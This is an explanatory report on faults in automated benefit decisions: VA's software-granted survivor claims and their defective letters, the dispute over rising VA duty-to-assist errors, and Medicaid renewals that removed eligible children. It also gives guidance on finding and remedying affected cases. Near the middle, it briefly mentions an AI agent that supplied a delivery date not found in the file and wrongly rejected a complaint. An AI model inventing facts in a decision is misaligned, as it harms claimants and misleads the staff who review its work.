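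In its April 2026 review, VA OIG examined grants from September 2023 through August 2024 and estimated that about 8,100 were within its scope. Early tests had suggested that claims involving hypertension (high blood pressure) were riskier, so the inspectors drew one sample of 80 claims in which hypertension had caused or contributed to the death and another of 80 with other causes. They weighted the results because hypertension accounted for only about 12% of the grants.

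| Deficiency | Found in the 160 sampled claims | Estimate for all 8,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision didn't list the evidence properly | 160 | At least 8,000 |
| Decision lacked the long explanation that VA's manual required | 159 | At least 7,900 |
| Letter didn't list the evidence properly | 145 | At least 7,000 |
| Letter left out findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | At least 7,000 |
| Internal summary sheet was in the wrong order | 134 | About 6,500 |
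| Payment was wrong | 9 | At least 190 |

The evidence supported most of the grants, so most of these deficiencies cost nobody any money. The order of an internal sheet hardly matters, but the missing favourable findings could matter later. A favourable finding is a fact that VA has accepted, such as that the death was service-related, and it normally binds officials who look at the claim again. A survivor who doesn't know about a finding can't point to it. The letters also described evidence vaguely, for example as "The application" without a form number or date, so survivors couldn't tell whether VA had considered everything they sent.

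The payments were wrong because the system granted benefits for conditions unrelated to military service, failed to verify who was eligible, set wrong start dates and left out extra money for a caregiver. *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a claim that the system approved in two days, with payments totalling $22,692. The veteran had died of hypertension, which the system confused with pulmonary hypertension, a different condition. Linking the two would have required a medical opinion.

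The review's figure of at least $2.7 million in improper payments is deliberately cautious. The central estimate was $6.7 million, from about 5% of the grants. But that estimate is based on nine claims, and the true figure could plausibly be between $1.6 million and $11.8 million. Nieberg describes the $2.7 million as overpayments, but it also includes underpayments.

### Why VA's own checks didn't catch the faults

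In April 2020, a VA analyst had reported the main fault, which was that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. VA closed the report the same month without changing anything, reasoning that the letter would mention the application and the decision would mention the death certificate. The unit that took this view had also written the automation rules. When the inspectors checked 20 more decisions from September and October 2025, they found similar errors.

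VA's quality checks could pass an automated claim that had a defective letter. The checklist for automated claims covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly and followed its rules, and whether the benefit should have been granted. Unlike the checklist for claims that staff process, it didn't cover the summary of evidence or everything the law requires in a letter.

VA argues that the two checklists will never be the same, because the one for staff is designed to find variation between people, which software doesn't have. This is a good reason to check fewer automated letters, but not to check less of each one. If a fixed rule leaves something out, it does so every time, so a thorough check of one letter could have revealed the problem.

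VA also maintains that the automated decisions comply with the law, which sets no minimum number of favourable findings and doesn't specify whether they belong in the decision or the letter. But the letters' section on findings typically just referred survivors to a generic attachment about the legal criteria. VA staff had agreed during the review that findings were missing.

Another objection was that the inspectors hadn't shown why hypertension claims were "more prone to error". They replied that they had never concluded this. They had only sampled those claims more heavily, which doesn't bias the overall estimates if the weighting is correct.

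In March 2025, the month VA learned of the preliminary findings, it removed the requirement for long explanations from its manual. Staff had often written short ones anyway, so the old rule may have been unnecessary. But the manual still requires extra text for decisions that need it, and the software can't identify those decisions.

The review also questioned what VA had told Congress. The PACT Act of 2022 required VA to submit a plan for modernising its benefits systems and to describe how it would incorporate certain principles. Under these principles, automation "should not be end-to-end", and claims processors should continue to make the decisions to approve claims. Automation should also make decisions faster and more accurate without weakening due process or VA's duty to notify claimants. Neither the plan VA submitted in March 2023 nor its December 2024 supplement disclosed that software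 was granting some survivors' claims on its own.

A week before the Act became law, VA's lawyers had advised that these principles were aspirational, because they use the word "should" and VA only had to describe how it would incorporate them. On that reading, the automatic grants may well be legal. But that advice doesn't explain why VA left them out of the plan, since the Act did require a description.

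VA OIG closed two of its three recommendations on 8 July 2026, after VA had revised the checklist and consulted its lawyers. The third, to fix the decisions and letters, remained open, and VA aimed to finish that work by 31 October on a new platform. VA's published response describes improvements to future decisions but doesn't mention rechecking old grants or sending corrected letters.

### The dispute over a fivefold rise in errors

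VA employees decide disability claims, but software increasingly gathers the evidence. A tool called Automated Decision Support, introduced in December 2021, collects medical records for certain conditions, searches them for keywords and data, and writes a summary. If it finds too little evidence, it orders a medical examination. Otherwise the claim goes to an employee, who uses the summary when deciding it.

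VA has a legal duty to help veterans obtain evidence. Deciding a claim without a necessary examination, for example, is a duty-to-assist error. KSL published an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, that found VA counted more than 66,000 such errors in fiscal year 2021 and over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. VA denies that the tool is causing errors. It attributes the rise to higher-level reviews, in which a more senior employee decides a claim again, and says the number of denials that go to such a review quadrupled between 2020 and 2026.

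CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, an analysis by a law firm, gives yearly figures for these reviews.

| | Fiscal year 2021 | Latest figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-gathering errors | 66,000 | 329,000 (2026) | 5.0 times |
| Higher-level reviews | 115,835 | 283,975 (2025) | 2.5 times |
| Share of reviewed decisions sent back | 23% | 35% (2026) | 1.5 times |

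If errors had grown only as fast as reviews, there would have been about 162,000 in 2026, roughly half the actual number. VA's explanation seems to account for part of the rise, and it would explain more if reviews increased again in 2026. It sounds stronger when the comparison starts in 2020, because reviews nearly doubled between 2020 and 2021. More reviews also don't explain why a larger share of them sent the decision back. The Beam asked VA's spokesman about this, but he didn't address it.

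VA processed a record 3 million claims in fiscal year 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* (2026). Dividing the 329,000 errors by that number gives about 11 errors per 100 claims, but this isn't an error rate, because one claim can contain several errors and a review may take place in a later year than the decision. VA also counts these errors only when a veteran appeals, so it could be missing many others.

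VA says its staff get almost 94% of issues right, based on a sample that includes approvals as well as denials. This is compatible with the other figures, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. An accuracy rate per issue can also overstate how many claims are free of mistakes. If claims cover five conditions each, and every condition has an independent 6% chance of a mistake, about 27% of the claims will contain at least one.

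None of this shows how much the tool contributed. By April 2026 it was handling about 50,000 claims a month, or about a fifth of all claims if the total stayed near 3 million a year. Suppose it also accounted for a fifth of reviewed decisions, and reviewers still sent back 23% of the others. To bring the overall rate to 35%, they would have had to send back 83% of the decisions that used the tool. The tool is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, unless the claims it handled make up much more than a fifth of appeals.

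The errors have many other possible causes. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony by GAO's chief scientist, describes surges in claims, complicated new rules under the PACT Act, and gaps in staff training and in the oversight of contractors' medical examinations. Representative Nikki Budzinski said at a hearing covered by FedScoop that VA had also lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* links mistakes to the pressure to clear old claims quickly.

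There is still good evidence that this kind of software can miss things. Staff in three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often overlooks details. In a 2025 appeal, the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's actual treatment records. VA had denied his asthma claim without an asthma examination.

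VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) studied an early project that VA launched in December 2021 for veterans who wanted a higher disability rating for hypertension. Its automated summaries missed blood pressure readings and medication, and got some readings wrong. The inspectors examined 60 claims and found that VA had decided 16 incorrectly, but they mainly blamed the project's written guidance, which differed from VA's manual. Someone who only compared error rates before and after the project began could easily have blamed the software for all 16.

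The inspectors found deficiencies in summaries that VA's internal review had rated 100% accurate. A contractor later found deficiencies in every summary it examined. VA's quality staff had checked the decisions in only three of the project's 183 claims and found no errors. Even if 27% of all the decisions were wrong, a sample of three would contain no errors about 39% of the time.

To settle the current dispute, VA could compare claims processed with the tool to claims processed without it, matching them by condition and filing month. It would have to recheck a random sample of both groups, including approvals and denials that nobody appealed. Outsiders can't make this comparison because VA's published statistics don't separate human mistakes from automated ones.

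### How Medicaid renewals removed eligible children

During the pandemic, US states had to keep people enrolled in Medicaid. GAO found that 27 million people, about a third of those enrolled, lost coverage after full eligibility checks resumed in April 2023. Many of them were no longer eligible.

Before removing anyone, a state had to try to renew each person's coverage using data it already held, such as wage records. If the data weren't sufficient, the state sent a form and could end the coverage of anyone who didn't return it. But some states' systems applied the data check to whole households instead of individuals.

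A hypothetical mother and child have an income of twice the federal poverty level. That is too high for an adult to qualify in most states, but all except two states cover children at that level. The state therefore has enough data to renew the child's coverage, but not the mother's. Its system sends a form for both of them. The mother ignores it, perhaps because she has a new job with health insurance, and both lose coverage. On file, the child's case looks like any other in which nobody returned the form.

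Georgetown CCF's *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023) reports that an investigation by CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, revealed the problem that August. NAMD, the association of state Medicaid directors, said the issue hadn't emerged before. The system in Illinois was working as designed; state officials later told GAO that they hadn't understood the federal guidance to require a separate test for each person.

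On 30 August, CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) told every state to test its system and report back within two weeks. The first count of those affected, in CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023), was 30 states, including the District of Columbia, and nearly 500,000 people. GAO later counted 29 states and about 420,000 people in 28 of them, as the other state had fixed its system before anyone lost coverage. CMS officials told GAO that all 420,000 had their coverage back by January 2024.

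CMS relied on states to assess their own systems, and its officials told GAO that some states had mistakenly believed they complied. Even a correct self-assessment could be falsely reassuring. Texas had reported no household problem, but Georgetown CCF pointed out that the state's automatic renewals were "barely happening at all" and that it had already removed at least 500,000 children. An office that finds one fault should therefore look for others that harm the same people.

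### Stopping the fault and finding everyone affected

The CMS letter is a good model for a repair. In it, CMS told affected states to stop the removals immediately, without waiting for new software. States that chose a pause as their interim safeguard had to suspend all their Medicaid renewals if they couldn't tell which households were at risk. An office should also check whether other rules rely on the same false assumption, because Australia's employment department paused one kind of unlawful cancellation but missed another.

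Next, the office has to find the affected cases from its logs. It should search for the conditions that trigger the fault, because a search based on complaints will miss everyone who didn't complain. For Medicaid, the search should find every household of two or more that lost coverage over an unreturned form even though the state already had enough data to renew one of its members. The search works only if the log records what data the system had, which version of the rule it used and what it did. Staff should then check a random sample of the cases the search left out, in case it was too narrow.

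If a state couldn't quickly identify the individuals affected, CMS required it to reinstate the whole household. Some ineligible adults probably regained coverage, but eligible children didn't have to wait for a manual check. At 45 minutes per household, checking 1,000 households would take 750 hours, or about a month's work for five people.

An AI agent's errors are harder to trace, because there may be no single faulty rule. In the case of the agent that estimated a delivery date and wrongly rejected a complaint as late, the office could search the agent's log for every case in which it supplied a date that wasn't in the file, and have staff decide those cases again. Rerunning the agent isn't a reliable way to find out what it did, because it may take different steps the second time, so the office has to keep the original record, including the documents the agent opened and the model and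 instructions it used.

### Undoing the consequences

The agency then needs to make up for the harm to the people affected. CMS required states to restore coverage from the date it had ended and to tell people how to get unpaid medical bills covered. States couldn't ask for proof of eligibility for that period. A benefits office may also have to cancel a debt or restore a discount that depended on the benefit. Restoring coverage can't undo some harm, such as a doctor's appointment that a child missed while coverage was cut off.

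Overpayments need a different approach. If the office discovers that a survivor has received a benefit by mistake, it should give her notice and a chance to respond before it stops the payments. Whether she has to repay the money is a separate question, and the answer should take into account that the office made the mistake.

The letter to each person should explain what went wrong, what the office has corrected and what, if anything, they still need to do. It should also give them a way to report losses the office doesn't know about, such as a late fee on their rent. People who received the right amount but a defective letter should get a corrected one if the defect affects their rights, as a missing favourable finding might.

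### Changing the rule and starting again

Fixing the software can take much longer than restoring coverage. In the meantime, CMS let states suspend renewals, extend coverage by up to 12 months, or have staff check every member of a household that hadn't returned its form. In April 2024, some states were still doing the individual renewals by hand. These manual reviews need the same protection against complacency as any other review.

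CMS officials also warned that changes to these systems can have unintended consequences. The office should therefore run old cases through the new rule before using it, as it would before a launch. The affected cases should now get the correct result, and the others should get the same result as before unless there is a good reason for a change. The test should include cases near the boundary, such as a household in which one child has turned 19 and another hasn't.

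The replay may also show that the office has overpaid some people. The office should decide beforehand what to do about them, or claimants may suspect that the real purpose is to take money back. VA dropped a plan to scan 1.2 million closed disability claims for fraud after veterans objected, according to My Military Benefits' *VA Drops 10-Year AI Claims Review Plan After Veteran Backlash* (2026).

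The office should set the conditions for restarting before it sees the test results, while nobody is yet tempted to accept a near miss. For the Medicaid fault, it could require that:

- the new rule gives the right result for every known affected household;
- somebody outside the team that wrote the rule has approved the tests;
- staff check every removal from a household of two or more during the first month;
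- removals stop again if even one eligible child loses coverage through the same fault.

The number of cases staff should check after the restart depends on how common the fault was. VA OIG's 20 extra decisions were enough to show that the letters still had problems, because nearly all the letters had been defective. If a fault affects 2% of cases, a sample of 20 would contain no errors about two times in three, even if nobody had fixed anything.
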